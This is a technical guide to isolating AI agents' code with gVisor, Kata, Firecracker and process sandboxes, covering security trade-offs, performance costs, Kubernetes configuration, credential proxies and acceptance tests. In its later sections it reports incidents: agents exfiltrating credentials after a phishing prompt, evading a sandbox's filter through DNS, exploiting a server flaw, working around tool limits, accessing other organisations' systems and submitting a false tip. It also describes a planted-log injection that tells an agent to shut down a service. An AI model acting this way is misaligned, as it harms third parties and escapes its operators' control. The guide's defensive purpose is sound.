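| What an attacker faces after taking over that kernel | Host system calls, limited by a seccomp filter | The VMM's devices, virtiofsd and KVM |
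| Device emulation | None | Depends on the VMM |
| Processor virtualisation | Optional | Required |

Kata's first barrier, the guest kernel, is probably weaker than gVisor's, the Sentry. The guest runs a real Linux kernel, so a published Linux exploit may work on it but is unlikely to work on the Sentry. Kata makes up for this at the second barrier. An attacker who takes over a Kata guest must break out of the virtual machine before making any host system call, whereas one who takes over the Sentry can make any host system call that the filter permits, including `openat` in the default configuration.

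Settings can matter more than the choice of product. Firecracker with one virtual disk exposes much less to attack than QEMU with a GPU and several shared folders. A carefully configured gVisor sandbox could well be safer than a Kata sandbox with many devices attached.

Expert advice tends to favour virtual machines. Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation*, from a Kubernetes project for running agents, recommends Kata to operators who need the "strongest security boundary". NVIDIA requires at least a single-tenant virtual machine for agents that write and run arbitrary code, because containers share a kernel. That is a strong argument against ordinary containers but a weaker one against gVisor. None of this advice is based on tests of attacks against both designs under comparable conditions. The case for Kata is strongest when the operator can limit the virtual machine to a few devices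 and wants protection that doesn't depend on filtering host system calls.

### Hardware and cloud support

Kata needs a processor with virtualisation features and permission to use them. Most server processors have these features, so Kata can usually run on a physical machine. A rented cloud machine is usually a virtual machine already, and Kata can run inside it only if the provider allows nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another). gVisor's systrap mode does not need nested virtualisation.

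Support at the three largest providers varies:

- **AWS** effectively required physical ("bare-metal") machines for this until early 2026, according to The Stack. AWS re:Post dates nested virtualisation on ordinary machines to February 2026, when it covered three Intel-based families. AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* now lists more than a dozen, including M7i, C8i and R8i, at no extra charge.
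- **Google Cloud** supports nested virtualisation with KVM, but not on its E2 machines, on Arm processors or on AMD processors other than N4D. Google Cloud warns that programs limited by the processor may run at least 10% slower, and those limited by storage or networking may lose more.
- **Microsoft Azure** already supported it in 2017, as AIwire (2017) reported. Support depends on the machine size, so operators should check the size they plan to rent.

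With nested virtualisation, a script that escapes from Kata reaches the operator's rented machine. The provider's hypervisor still separates that machine from other customers, but every other sandbox on it is at risk. AWS takes responsibility for isolation between rented machines and leaves the inner hypervisor and its guests to the customer. It suggests that customers with demanding performance needs consider bare metal.

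Red Hat's Kata product can avoid nesting with a feature called peer pods. According to a Red Hat technical article, the Kata shim has the cloud provider create a separate virtual machine for the pod instead of starting one on the same machine. Red Hat's *Release notes* cover this arrangement on Azure and Google Cloud. Each pod then gets the provider's normal boundary between rented machines, but the operator has to pay for a cloud machine per pod and give the software permission to create them.

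### Claude Cowork's local virtual machine

A virtual machine can also protect a user's own computer. Anthropic's Claude Cowork does office work on the user's desktop. Its users are less likely than programmers to know whether a command is dangerous, so Anthropic chose a virtual machine as a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. It uses Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and the Host Compute Service on Windows.

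The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, file system and process list. It can access the workspace folder the user selects and the `.claude` settings folder, but no other files on the computer. The user can make a folder read-only, fully writable, or writable without delete permission. Cowork has to resolve symbolic links before it checks a path, since a link inside an approved folder could otherwise lead to a private file outside it.

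The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain and never enter the virtual machine. The machine receives a token with limited powers for each session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login. A script that takes over the guest can still misuse the token and damage files in the workspace, but it can't find the user's other passwords there. (The data theft through Anthropic's own service, described earlier, used files that the user had shared.)

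Anthropic describes six main isolation mechanisms. Two operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if Claude gained root access inside the machine. The other four depend on the guest kernel, so Anthropic kept them minimal and relied on the outer two for the rest. Red Hat's argument about shared kernels uses the same logic.

In the first version, the agent loop, which is the software that sends requests to the model and acts on its replies, ran inside the virtual machine with the code it produced. This had a security advantage, because no program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception to its restrictions. Claude Code, by contrast, has a process outside its sandbox that decides which commands to confine, and a persuasive prompt or a tired user can lead it to run a command unconfined.

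But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user fix it. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections the code can reach. However, a program with the user's access to the computer now acts on the model's replies. Any tool this program runs on the host is outside the virtual machine's protection, so the tool's code needs the same scrutiny as the virtual machine's boundary.

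Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which connect the model to other software such as a database through the Model Context Protocol standard, to the host. Some did not work inside the virtual machine because they needed to communicate with programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. Approving a server carelessly can undo much of the isolation. For example, if a server can read any file on the computer, Claude can use it to read files that a script in the virtual machine could not open.

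## Estimating the cost and choosing a runtime

Isolation adds running time and memory use. Published slowdowns range from none to 200 times, depending on what the sandboxed program does. An operator can make a usable estimate by considering the overhead of five things separately: starting the sandbox, running ordinary instructions, making system calls (especially to open files), using the network, and holding memory. The added time matters only as a share of the whole task, and many agents spend most of a task waiting for a model.

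In-process checks add little overhead. Microsoft reports that its policy engine evaluates an action in under 0.1 ms, and that this is the full overhead for a single agent in a single process. When agents exchange governed messages over a network, the expected overhead is 5 to 50 ms per message, mostly from cryptography and network travel. A single agent that makes 40 tool calls in one process therefore spends less than 4 ms on policy checks. Every sandbox adds more overhead than that, but the difference is a reason to avoid a sandbox only if someone would notice it.

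### Four runtimes on the same machine

Most published figures come from different machines, years and settings. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, ran Docker, gVisor, Kata and Firecracker on one rented physical machine with eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory. They used gVisor's default systrap platform and Kata's Dragonball VMM, gave each sandbox four virtual processors and 4 GB, and averaged five runs:

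| Test | Docker | gVisor | Kata | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a container from an image already on the machine | 572 ms | 684 ms | 1,913 ms | 2,422 ms |
| Checking for prime numbers, events per second | 368 | 367 | 367 | 184 |

Both authors work for Edera, which makes a competing hypervisor, so their comparisons among the other four products are more useful than their comparisons with Edera.

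The prime-number results match Anthropic's figure of about 0% overhead for computation under gVisor, and Kata did equally well, because the processor runs a script's ordinary instructions directly in both designs. Firecracker ran at half speed, which looks like a set-up problem, since Kata lost no speed on the same KVM. Moore and Zenla suspect that firecracker-containerd, the software they used to run containers in Firecracker, made poor use of the four virtual processors.

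Anthropic says that Firecracker can boot a virtual machine in under 125 ms. Moore and Zenla report a longer start-up time, but both figures can be right, because Anthropic's covers only the boot, while Moore and Zenla's also includes starting the container inside. An operator should time what a user would experience, from the request to the script's first line of output.

Small differences mean little even on one machine. Docker took 572 ms to start a container when the machine booted with KVM, but 381 ms when it booted Edera's hypervisor. For a fair test, *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) recommends using identical hardware, allocating equal processor and memory resources, recording software versions, and controlling settings such as cache and network modes.

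The version tested matters especially for gVisor. Bogomolov announced the faster systrap platform in April 2023, and direct file access followed two months later, so older benchmarks measure a slower product. Even the charts in gVisor's *Performance Guide* use ptrace, an earlier platform that, according to the guide, has by far the highest structural overhead.

### Starting a sandbox

Downloading software can take much longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sandbox needing three Python packages took 17.4 seconds to become ready when none of its image was on the machine. Downloading and unpacking the layer that contained the packages took 15.0 of those seconds. By comparison, the difference between Docker and Kata in Moore and Zenla's test was 1.3 seconds.

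An operator can avoid the download by keeping one large image with common packages on every machine, but Python still has to load them. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this with the image used by Kaggle, a data-science website, importing pandas, PyTorch and NLTK separately. Each import took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds from source code, or 1.0 to 2.8 seconds with bytecode compiled in advance. Operators can therefore easily shorten imports by compiling the packages once, when they build the image.

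The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has too many images to keep all of them on each machine. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that sampled containers read only 4 to 13% of the data in their images, so the company's platform fetches data when a program needs it. In a test with 8,192 containers, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes, compared with more than 60 when each machine downloaded complete images first.

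### System calls and files

Under gVisor, each system call has to reach the Sentry, and Anthropic estimates that simple calls take about twice as long. This rarely matters by itself. If a script makes 100,000 simple calls at an assumed 0.2 microseconds each, doubling the time adds 0.02 seconds.

gVisor slows down opening files more. According to Anthropic, programs that constantly open and close files run 10 to 200 times slower at worst. Suppose a software build opens 50,000 files, and each takes 5 microseconds to open on ordinary Linux. The build spends 0.25 seconds opening files on ordinary Linux, 2.5 seconds if opening is 10 times slower, and 50 seconds if it is 200 times slower. If the rest of the build takes five minutes, gVisor makes the whole build about 1% to 17% longer.

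The upper end may be out of date, because Anthropic gives no gVisor version for its range. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured file opens when requests still went through the Gofer. Direct file access made `stat`, which reads a file's details, more than twice as fast in gVisor's own test, but it cut the running time of more realistic workloads by only 12%. gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) explains that the Sentry also keeps the file tree in memory, so it can answer repeated `stat` calls quickly. In 2023, creating a folder or renaming a file still needed a call to the host kernel.

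Reading a file that is already open adds much less overhead. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the security design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company and estimates gVisor's overhead on sequential reads at 20 to 40%. A dataset that normally takes 2 seconds to read would take 2.4 to 2.8 seconds.

In a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles system calls itself. In Moore and Zenla's tests, Kata created processes faster than Docker but was slow to build the Linux kernel. They report build times relative to Edera's, in percentages that can be read two ways. Depending on the reading, the build took 1.7 to 2.6 times as long under gVisor as under Docker, and 1.6 to 2.2 times as long under Kata. Kata's slow builds may come from file access, since shared files have to cross between guest and host. An operator whose builds are slow under gVisor should therefore test Kata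 before switching.

File benchmarks can also mislead in gVisor's favour. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, a post on gVisor's mailing list, a user found gVisor five to six times faster than runc at random reads and writes. A sandbox can't speed up a disk, so gVisor was probably serving some of the data from memory. Timing the agent's own build is a better test.

### Network use

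Maiti estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection, and that a model call takes 500 to 3,000 ms. An agent that makes 40 model calls of 1.5 seconds each spends 60 seconds on them. If it opens a new connection for every call and gVisor adds 5 ms to each, the total rises by 0.2 seconds, or 0.33%. The added delay would be smaller for an agent that reuses its connections.

gVisor does badly when a program does little except handle network traffic. Moore and Zenla sent 10,000 requests to nginx, a web server, and report 15 ms for Docker and 220 ms for gVisor. (These are presumably times per request or per small batch, since no ordinary server answers 10,000 requests in 15 ms.) Kata was close to Edera's 18 ms. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a test of confidential containers for Arm processors, runc generally served nginx requests faster than Kata too.

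A reply in *Questions about gVisor's performance*, another mailing-list thread, says that networking and file access tend to be gVisor's largest overheads. It names Redis, an in-memory database, as one of the worst cases because Redis spends almost all its processor time on network traffic. A coding agent that tests software against a local Redis server could have slower tests as a result, even though its model calls are barely affected.

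Ordinary business software can have much lower overhead. Engineers at the Chinese financial company Ant wrote on gVisor's blog in 2021 that 70% of their applications had less than 1% overhead under gVisor, and another 25% had less than 3%. They had spent considerable effort finding and removing bottlenecks, so a new user shouldn't expect the same figures immediately.

### Memory

Memory often limits how many virtual machines fit on a server. If 100 Firecracker microVMs each use a full allowance of 512 MiB, the guests need 50 GiB. Anthropic puts Firecracker's overhead at under 5 MiB per machine, which adds less than 0.5 GiB. That figure excludes the guest kernel, services and cached files, which take up part of each guest's 512 MiB.

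The 50 GiB is a maximum, because the host supplies only the memory that a guest has touched. A guest that has used 150 MiB takes up roughly 150 MiB on the host. However, *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) points out that host memory use follows the guest's peaks and stays high afterwards. An agent that compiled a large program an hour ago may still occupy that memory while it waits for a model to respond.

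gVisor has no guest kernel, so each sandbox adds mainly the Sentry and Gofer processes. Once a program has memory, gVisor doesn't slow its reads and writes, but getting more memory is slower. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured this on a machine where other sandboxes were also requesting memory heavily. gVisor started from a lower speed than runc, and runc slowed down as the load from its neighbours grew. Firecracker's speed stayed steady because the guest kernel was reusing memory that the host had already supplied. A service with demanding customers may value that consistency more than a faster start.

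DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a single server. Its servers average about 1.5 TB of memory, or roughly 0.5 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM. DeepSeek uses the two for different work, so the difference in memory doesn't reflect isolation overhead alone. About 90% of these sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor time they request, so an operator can safely allocate more processor time than the server has. Memory is harder to overallocate because an idle agent's files and programs stay loaded.

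### Snapshots, warm pools and shared memory

A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's memory, taken after its software has loaded. Restoring one skips the boot and the package imports. Linux can start an ordinary process quickly by copying an existing one, but each virtual machine needs its own virtual devices and kernel records. For this reason, *Aquifer* (2026) describes snapshots as the main way to speed up slow microVM starts.

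Snapshots also help gVisor. Sivaraman and colleagues found that restoring one under gVisor took 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 ms per megabyte, so a 32 MB snapshot takes about 0.42 seconds and a 500 MB one almost 1.9 seconds. Putting every package into one snapshot would slow down scripts that need only a few of them, so their system, Readie, keeps 33 snapshots with different combinations of packages and picks the one that should be ready soonest. Its set-up time averaged 0.77 seconds, compared with 4.9 seconds for a single image containing every package. Readie's average rose to 1.86 seconds on scripts from an independent source.

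On three agent benchmarks, Readie cut total set-up time by a factor of 9.1 but total running time by a factor of only 1.3, because most of the remaining time went to running the agent's code. Operators should take snapshots before any user's data or credentials enter the sandbox, since every copy of a snapshot will contain whatever was in memory when it was taken.

A warm pool is a set of sandboxes the operator starts before anyone needs them. If ten requests arrive each second and Kata takes 1.9 seconds to start, the operator needs about 19 sandboxes starting or ready at any moment, plus spares for bursts. At 512 MiB each, 19 sandboxes could use up to 9.5 GiB of memory.

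Reusing a sandbox for the next task is cheaper but may leave files or background programs behind. DeepSeek reuses containers for short tasks, with what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup". Reuse can be reasonable when all the tasks belong to one company, but a service with several customers should destroy each sandbox after use.

DeepSeek also reduces memory use by letting microVMs read shared image files from one copy on the host. In a test, this lowered peak memory by 40.2%. The same reduction would bring the earlier example from about 50 GiB to about 30 GiB. But peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%, so sharing suits servers with processor time to spare. A separate method that returns unused guest memory to the host barely changed the peak but reduced memory use over the whole run by 21.2%.

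Tide, a research prototype, uses information from the agent's own software about when the agent is waiting for a model and when a tool has finished. The host can then move the waiting agent's memory to disk and discard the finished tool's memory. On six tasks with each of three coding agents, Tide reduced memory use over time by 34 to 45% and made the agents 1 to 5% slower. It needs changes to the guest kernel and to Firecracker, so most operators can't simply switch it on.

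Sharing memory between guests slightly weakens the separation between them. It is safest to share only read-only system images that contain no customer data.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox confines an ordinary program with the host kernel's rules, without a container image or a virtual machine. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one for Linux that needs no administrator rights. Landlock and seccomp enforce the fixed limits, such as which folders a script may read. When a decision depends on the situation, such as which server a script is contacting, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a separate process outside the script's control. The supervisor copies the address, checks it and makes the connection itself, so the script can't substitute a different address after the check.

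Sandlock added about 5 ms to the start of a simple command on a six-core workstation, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. If an agent starts a new sandbox for each of 200 short commands, Sandlock would add about 1 second in total, Docker would take about 53 seconds, and Kata would take more than six minutes at Moore and Zenla's start-up time. If all 200 commands run in one sandbox, the sandbox starts only once and the difference almost disappears.

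Redis ran at normal speed under Sandlock, within the test's margin of error, and at about 76% of normal speed under Docker. Rules that name particular servers add more delay because the supervisor has to handle each message. With these rules, a round trip between two local programs rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is still negligible compared with a model call.

Sandlock can also hold a script's file changes in a separate layer until the operator accepts or discards them. It can split a task into stages with different permissions, so that a stage that reads private files has no network access and passes on only its output. These features help protect against planted instructions, provided that the developer divides the task correctly.

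Sandlock starts with little overhead because it shares the host kernel, but this also means a script that exploits a kernel bug can escape. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from the attacks Sandlock is meant to stop, and they recommend microVMs when customers may be hostile to each other. Sandlock's memory limits are also weaker than those of control groups, because its supervisor counts memory requests and can miss some kinds of growth. Sandlock won't run if the kernel's version of Landlock is too old. Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock, and the paper's test of its protections covered only ten cases.

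Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a similar tool that works on Linux and macOS. It limits file access and sends network traffic through a proxy that allows only approved domains. By default the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a script may be able to disguise its real destination. Anthropic considers the tool a significant improvement for many individual developers and automated build systems. For anyone who needs protection from kernel bugs, it recommends gVisor or a separate virtual machine.

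### Choosing for four deployments

If an agent spends most of its time waiting for a model, speed is a poor reason to reject gVisor or a virtual machine. The choice should depend first on who could be harmed by an escape, and then on whether the agent's software runs acceptably in the sandbox.

A laptop is the hardest case because a coding agent needs the developer's tools, and the same machine often holds passwords and private keys. A process sandbox is enough for supervised work on familiar projects if its rules block access to those secrets. Unattended work on unfamiliar code justifies a microVM, such as the one provided by Docker Sandboxes, which is designed for coding agents. Prasakis ran 23 usability tests on five microVM sandboxes for macOS. Docker Sandboxes and Prasakis's own SideKernel passed 19, while the other three passed 12. Even the best two failed four tests, so it is worth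 trying one on a real project before adopting it.

A company can protect a server by running only the agent's scripts in gVisor and leaving its database and reviewed services outside. This also avoids gVisor's worst slowdowns. gVisor's *Production guide*, which covers trusted software, advises against sandboxing every application and recommends reducing outside access first.

A service that runs strangers' code has the strongest reason to pay for virtual machines, because one escape could expose many customers. In January 2025, Moore and Zenla wrote that the cheapest physical machine on AWS cost more than $4 an hour. Divided among 100 sandboxes, that is about 4 cents an hour each, but divided among three it is more than a dollar each. AWS has since added support for nested virtualisation, so a small service can avoid renting a whole physical machine.

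| Deployment | Starting choice | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, vetted tools | An in-process policy engine, with the application in an ordinary container | The model can't supply code, and the engine can check what each action means | A tool that accepts scripts, shell commands or unrestricted queries needs a sandbox |
| Coding agent on a laptop | A process sandbox limited to the project folder and approved servers | It starts in milliseconds and works with the developer's existing tools | Unattended work, unfamiliar code or secrets that must stay on the machine favour a microVM |
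| A single company's server | gVisor for the agent's scripts | It removes direct access to the host kernel and runs on ordinary cloud machines | Incompatible software or slow builds justify testing Kata; short, simple scripts may need only a language runtime inside a container |
| A service running strangers' code | A new Kata or Firecracker virtual machine for each customer's session | It gives each customer a separate kernel and limits interference between neighbours | Lack of virtualisation support or a need for more sandboxes per server favours a carefully configured gVisor; especially valuable data may justify separate physical machines |

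## Setting up, testing and operating the sandbox

gVisor and Kata protect a host only if the cluster actually uses them for the agent's scripts. A script that runs in an ordinary container by mistake produces the same spreadsheet summary as one in a sandbox, so an operator may not notice for months. A good set-up therefore includes tests that the sandbox refuses what it should refuse.

### Setting up a Kubernetes cluster

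For the spreadsheet agent, an operator who manages their own cluster can work in this order:

1. Install the runtime on the machines that will run agent code, which Kubernetes calls nodes. For gVisor, gVisor's *Containerd Quick Start* has the operator install `runsc` and its containerd shim, add an entry for `runsc` to containerd's configuration file, and restart containerd.
2. Define a RuntimeClass, an object that gives the runtime a name for pods to use. It links a name such as `gvisor` to the entry in containerd's configuration, which Kubernetes calls the handler. If only some nodes have the runtime, the RuntimeClass can direct pods to those nodes by their label. For Kata, it should also declare the memory that each virtual machine needs for itself, so that Kubernetes doesn't put too many pods on a node.
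3. Select the RuntimeClass by setting `runtimeClassName` in the pod's definition.
4. Remove the service-account token. Kubernetes normally gives every pod this credential for its own API, and a script could use it to send commands to the cluster.
5. Limit files and resources. The pod needs one temporary folder with a size limit, a read-only file system everywhere else, no folders from the host, and caps on memory, processor time and disk. Kubernetes keeps the cap on the number of processes in each node's settings, so the operator has to set it there.
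6. Deny all network traffic by default, then allow individual destinations if the agent needs them.
7. Destroy the pod when the session ends. This also deletes its temporary folder. A deadline stops any pod that the application forgets.

These definitions cover steps 2 to 6 for gVisor, plus the deadline:

```yaml
apiVersion: node.k8s.io/v1
kind: RuntimeClass
metadata:
  name: gvisor
handler: runsc
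scheduling:
  nodeSelector:
    sandbox-runtime: gvisor
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: session-17
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  runtimeClassName: gvisor
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  activeDeadlineSeconds: 1800
  restartPolicy: Never
  volumes:
  - name: work
    emptyDir:
      sizeLimit: 300Mi
  containers:
  - name: python
    image: registry.example/python-sandbox@sha256:<digest>
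    resources:
      limits:
        memory: 1Gi
        cpu: "1"
        ephemeral-storage: 400Mi
    securityContext:
      runAsNonRoot: true
      runAsUser: 1000
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
    volumeMounts:
    - name: work
      mountPath: /tmp
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
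  name: deny-all
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
```

(A Kubernetes namespace, such as `agent-sandboxes` here, is a named group of objects in the cluster. It is unrelated to the Linux namespaces that separate containers.)

Step 3 is the easiest to miss, because a pod created without it gets the default runtime with no warning. The operator can prevent this with an admission policy, a rule that the Kubernetes API server applies before it accepts a new object. For the `agent-sandboxes` namespace, the rule can require `has(object.spec.runtimeClassName) && object.spec.runtimeClassName == 'gvisor'`. The API server then rejects any pod that would otherwise run in an ordinary container.

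Step 6 can also fail silently. Kubernetes relies on a separate network plugin to enforce network policies, and some plugins ignore them. The cluster accepts the policy above even if its plugin will not enforce it.

If the agent needs an outside service, the operator runs into a further limitation, because standard network policies list IP addresses and most services change theirs. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for agents on Kubernetes, recommends policies that use domain names. The three largest cloud providers differ in how much of this they supply:

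| | Google GKE | Azure AKS | Amazon EKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runtime | Managed gVisor | Managed Kata, on Azure Linux nodes | None; the operator installs and patches one |
| Network rules by domain name | Built in, up to 50 addresses per name | Paid add-on, which may slow down above about 1,000 requests a second per pod | Needs the Cilium network plugin or a proxy |

A sandbox needs a separate rule for DNS requests, the lookups that turn names into addresses. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI that a research agent reached an outside chatbot by hiding its traffic in DNS requests, which the sandbox's network filter didn't cover. The `deny-all` policy blocks DNS along with everything else, which suits a script that only reads a spreadsheet. Podala Narasimha's example policy for agents that need a network lets them look up any name, so an operator who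 copies it should narrow that rule.

### What Agent Sandbox automates

Creating and deleting a pod for every session takes a fair amount of code. The Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox supplies most of it. It adds a Sandbox object to Kubernetes for a single long-running workload that keeps its identity and storage. It also provides templates for new sandboxes, and warm pools of sandboxes started in advance. In the project's example, an application takes a sandbox from a pool, runs a command, reads the output and terminates the sandbox in a `finally` block, which Python runs even if the command fails. If the application itself crashes, Python never reaches that block, so the operator still needs to set a deadline for deleting the sandbox.

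Agent Sandbox doesn't isolate anything by itself. According to its *gVisor Isolation* guide, the operator first installs gVisor and then adds `runtimeClassName: gvisor` to the Sandbox. GKE sells a managed version that includes gVisor and blocks network traffic by default. The project's interface is still changing, so the operator should expect to revise Sandbox definitions after upgrades.

### Keeping credentials outside

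A script that can read a credential can try to send it somewhere. Anthropic recommends using a proxy outside the sandbox to add credentials to outgoing requests. The script sends a request without a credential, and the proxy checks the destination against a list, adds the credential, forwards the request and logs it.

Ghosh's Tracekit Box, an open-source system, runs each agent job in a Firecracker virtual machine that has no network card and can reach only a few services on the host. Programs in the machine get a placeholder instead of the real key. The host's proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only in one header and only for servers that the operator has tied to that key. It also removes the key from any reply that repeats it.

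An ordinary proxy can't add a key to a script's HTTPS request because the request is encrypted. The operator can use a proxy that decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again, but this requires installing the proxy's certificate in the sandbox. Alternatively, a developer can write a tool that accepts a simple command, such as "fetch this repository", and makes the authenticated request from outside the sandbox. This avoids the certificate, but each service needs its own tool. Some programs ignore proxy settings, including Node.js's built-in `fetch()` by default. Under default-deny rules, these programs fail with a connection error, which is annoying but safe.

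Credentials also get into sandboxes through shared folders. A project folder may hold passwords in a `.env` file or cloud keys in a JSON file, and the agent can still read them if the folder is mounted read-only. Anthropic suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs. Tracekit Box automatically leaves out files with common credential names, but filtering by name will miss a password pasted into a notes file.

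The proxy stops a script from stealing a key, but the script can still use the key through the proxy. The key should therefore allow only what the task requires.

### Moving the policy engine out of the process

The policy engine should run outside the sandbox for the same reason the keys are kept there. Suppose the spreadsheet agent is also allowed to update customers' credit limits. Its script can't reach the customer database, because the network rules allow only one destination, a gateway in a separate pod. The script sends the gateway a request to raise customer 4471's limit to $5,000. The gateway identifies the sandbox and checks with the policy engine whether this agent may make this change. If the rules require approval, the gateway holds the request until a manager responds. If the change is allowed, the gateway adds the database credential, makes the change and records the result.

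The script now can't skip the policy engine, because it has no other route to the database. It also can't alter the engine, because the kernel boundary separates the script from the engine's memory. The engine still receives the customer number and the amount, which are required to evaluate the request.

Logs should be kept outside the sandbox for the same reason, and the gateway is a natural place to write them. The manifests for hash checks can stay with the build system, in storage that the agent's account can't change.

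Podala Narasimha adds a second check for agents that manage a Kubernetes cluster. In one example, an attacker plants a log entry telling the agent to shut down a company's checkout service by scaling it to zero copies. If the agent obeys, the gateway blocks the request because its rules cover a tool's arguments as well as its name. If the gateway is misconfigured, or the agent bypasses it with a stolen token, an admission policy makes the API server refuse the change. Each human approval covers one exact request and expires, so an agent can't reuse it for something else. Podala Narasimha hasn't measured how often the design stops attacks or how much it slows an agent down.

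The operator has to decide what happens when the gateway or its log is unavailable. Tracekit Box stops the job if it can't record an event it must keep. This is the right default for agents that change important data, although a logging failure will then stop the agents too.

### Harm through permitted channels

Agent code in a strong sandbox with a careful gateway can still do damage through the connections the operator allows. Three cases at Anthropic had different causes, and none involved a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor.

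In the phishing exercise, Claude Code could read an employee's cloud credentials file and contact an address the attacker chose, and it sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A virtual machine would have helped only if it had kept the file out of the agent's reach or blocked unapproved destinations. When the researchers shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would reveal whether an agent had picked up the prompt. Operators should treat their own incident reports as untrusted input too, since agents may read them.

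The Claude Cowork leak went through an address on the approved list. Anthropic had approved its own service so that Cowork could call the model, but this also allowed file uploads to any customer's account. The company had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function available at that address.

The replacement proxy checks for the virtual machine's own token and blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This is a compromise, since code that took over the guest kernel could presumably tamper with the proxy. Operators should write down what a request to each address on their own list can upload, publish or change. For instance, a coding agent that only downloads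 packages can use a read-only mirror of the package registry.

The third case had no attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and considers the real-world impact minimal.

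Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Random selection will eventually include a page where a submission has consequences. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

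A submitted form is an ordinary web request, so gVisor or Kata would have let it through. An operator who wants an agent to practise on websites can give it saved copies or test sites. If the agent has to use live sites, the gateway can hold form submissions for a person to approve, but this adds more permission prompts, which people may approve without reading.

### Acceptance checks

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Trying to reach an outside address before each evaluation would probably have exposed the mistake.

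The checks below should use a trusted test image and run before any agent code, because a hostile script could fake a passing result.

| What to confirm | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor answers the system calls | Run `dmesg` in the pod | The output includes "Starting gVisor..." |
| Kata supplies its own kernel | Run `uname -r` in the pod and on the node | The versions differ |
| Forbidden destinations fail | Try a public website by name and by IP address, the Kubernetes API, another sandbox and the cloud metadata address | Every attempt fails |
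| The permitted route works | Send the gateway one harmless request and one that its policy forbids | The gateway accepts one, refuses the other and logs both |
| No host credentials are visible | List environment variables, mounted folders and `/var/run/secrets` | No tokens, keys or host folders appear |
| Limits take effect | Try to use 2 GiB of memory in a pod limited to 1 GiB | The test program dies and other pods keep running |
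| A missing runtime stops the pod | Use a RuntimeClass whose handler no node has | The container never starts |
| The RuntimeClass is compulsory | Submit a pod without `runtimeClassName` | The API server rejects it |
| Nothing survives the session | Write a file, destroy the sandbox and create another | The file is gone |

Testing the cloud metadata address matters because a program on a rented machine can often use that address to get credentials for the operator's cloud account. Testing the permitted route matters too, because a sandbox with a broken network would pass every test that checks whether forbidden destinations are blocked.

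The tests in the first two rows check the running kernel. Agent Sandbox's guides to gVisor and Kata suggest a command that prints each pod's `runtimeClassName`. This shows which runtime the operator asked for, but the command would print the same value if someone had pointed the `gvisor` RuntimeClass at the wrong handler. The two kernel versions in the Kata test could match by coincidence, so if they match, the operator can look on the node for the virtual machine monitor's process.

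A missing runtime can look different from one cluster to another. According to Kubernetes' *Runtime Class*, the pod enters a permanent Failed state. In *gVisor pod fail to create pod sandbox*, a Linux Foundation forum post, a user's pod instead stayed in "ContainerCreating" while the node reported 71 times in 15 minutes that no runtime for "runsc" was configured. The user's configuration file did have an entry for `runsc`, so an entry alone doesn't show that containerd can use the runtime. containerd may not have restarted since someone edited the file, or the file may use the wrong format, since gVisor's guide suggests a different version header for containerd 2. The acceptance test should look for a container that never starts, whichever state Kubernetes reports.

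Operators can automate all of these checks. Tracekit Box has 13 such checks, including one for the missing network card and one for the metadata address, and they run on a real KVM machine as part of the project's automated tests. The test takes 28.5 seconds, including downloading an image and booting the virtual machine. That is short enough for an operator to repeat the checks after every change to the nodes, network plugin or runtime.

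### Day-to-day problems

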